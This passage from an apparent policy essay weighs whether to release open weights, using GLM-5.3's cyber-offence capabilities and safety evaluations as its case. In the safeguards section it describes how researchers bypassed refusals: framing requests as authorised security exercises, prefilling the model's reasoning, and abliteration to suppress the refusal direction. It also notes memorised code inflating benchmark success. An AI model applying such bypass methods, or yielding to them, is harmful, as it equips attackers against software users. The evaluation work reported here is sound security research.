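The US government's assessment of GLM-5.3 came on 17 September from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to Kumari, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag, based on Epoch AI's own cyber index. CAISI's comparison included American models available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 compared better with the models most people could use than the four-month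 gap suggests.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. But Mythos Preview dates from April, and Z.ai reported that the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on the same benchmark, ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. CNA notes that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures. Z.ai and Anthropic evidently scored the test differently, so their percentages aren't comparable.

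The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times).

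In another test, Irregular planted bugs in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted change, but this ability is less useful against software it has never seen. Irregular has also observed this in closed models, so memorisation affects the scores of both open and closed models.

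The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash may matter more for judging small models. An Anthropic researcher gave it public information about two known flaws, and it chained them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. The model didn't discover the flaws, but attackers often exploit known flaws before users install the fix. Z.ai released Flash under an MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

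### How long the safeguards lasted

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, added systems to screen requests, and said it would offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. It can enforce those limits on its own servers, but someone running the downloaded model can leave out the screening and edit the weights.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refused a plainly malicious request. It engaged 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the start of its reasoning for it.

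They also tried abliteration, which weakens a model's tendency to refuse. This typically means finding a pattern in the model's internal activations that goes with refusing and changing the weights to suppress it. The altered GLM-5.3 engaged every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one and 2% on the other, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Outside developers published their own altered versions within days of the launch.

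A company that hosts a model can counter misleading prompts with better classifiers, but it can't stop someone from editing a downloaded copy of the model. CAISI said that users who host GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts.

Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and has accused Z.ai of copying its models, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, and Anthropic says its own findings about the model's abilities broadly match CAISI's.

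The episode is also evidence against the claim that withholding achieves little. GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The count is Anthropic's own, and finding a vulnerability is only the first step to fixing it. Even so, defenders can use a head start like that, although someone may eventually copy part of the model.

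### What people gain from open weights

Open weights allow research that a closed API prevents. Barbero and colleagues could measure memorisation only in models whose developers had published both weights and training data, and most of the distillation experiments described earlier used downloaded models. Outsiders also need the weights to study how a model works or how easily its safeguards can be removed.

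Open-weight models also help small companies compete. Thinking Machines presents Inkling as a base for customers to adapt, and doesn't claim that it is the strongest model available. A firm with good data and a modest budget can build on it without a larger competitor's permission. Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work for roughly half the running cost, which puts pressure on the prices of closed models too.

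A hospital can run a small open model on its own computers, so patient notes never leave the building. The hospital also keeps its copy if the supplier withdraws the model. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government decided to block foreign access, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes the suspension as an opportunity for GLM-5.2.

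Defenders also benefit from open weights. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July attack, when American models refused to help. Z.ai argues that a few closed providers shouldn't control advanced defensive tools, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai gains customers from this argument, but small security teams do have trouble getting into programmes for vetted users.

Many of these benefits come from having some good open model, and the hospital may already have several to choose from. One more similar model adds little benefit or danger. A developer should therefore judge how much benefit and danger its model would add, given the models people can already download.

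### What to compare before release

The developer should first compare its model with the best open-weight model, after preparing both as an attacker would, by weakening their refusals, training them further on the dangerous task, and giving them the usual tools. If it prepares only its own model this way, the comparison will exaggerate the difference. Cyber tests should use code that neither model has seen, because memorised code can inflate a score.

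Then it should ask what harm the extra ability could do without safeguards. A five-point lead on a benchmark may be trivial if it comes from tidier summaries, but serious if it means that someone with no training can turn a published flaw into a working attack. The harm also includes the exposure of any private information that the training-data test reveals.

Withholding a model's weights delays access to its capabilities only until someone else's open model can match them, so the last thing to estimate is how many months that will take. That time may be shrinking for cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. For a small model well below the frontier, the delay will usually be shorter, or zero.

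The months gained by delaying publication are useful only if someone uses them to reduce the risk. A developer can give vetted defenders early access and tell software makers what the model finds, then publish the weights when the risk has fallen. Without such a plan, a delay mostly makes honest users wait.

Developers can also sell access first and release the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and the US CAISI tested its cyber skills together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai used its two-week delay to evaluate GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners. Eleven days or two weeks is enough time to run benchmarks and stop the weight release if something goes badly wrong, but not enough for software makers to fix hundreds of newly found bugs and get customers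 to install the updates.

These comparisons will usually favour publishing the small office assistant. It can do nothing dangerous that free models can't, so withholding it would not delay misuse. The lender should keep its credit model private, because publication would give rivals the whole product and might help them reconstruct the training data. The laboratory with the coding model could publish the weights of its public version and keep the full version's weights private until an open model is about as good at hacking.
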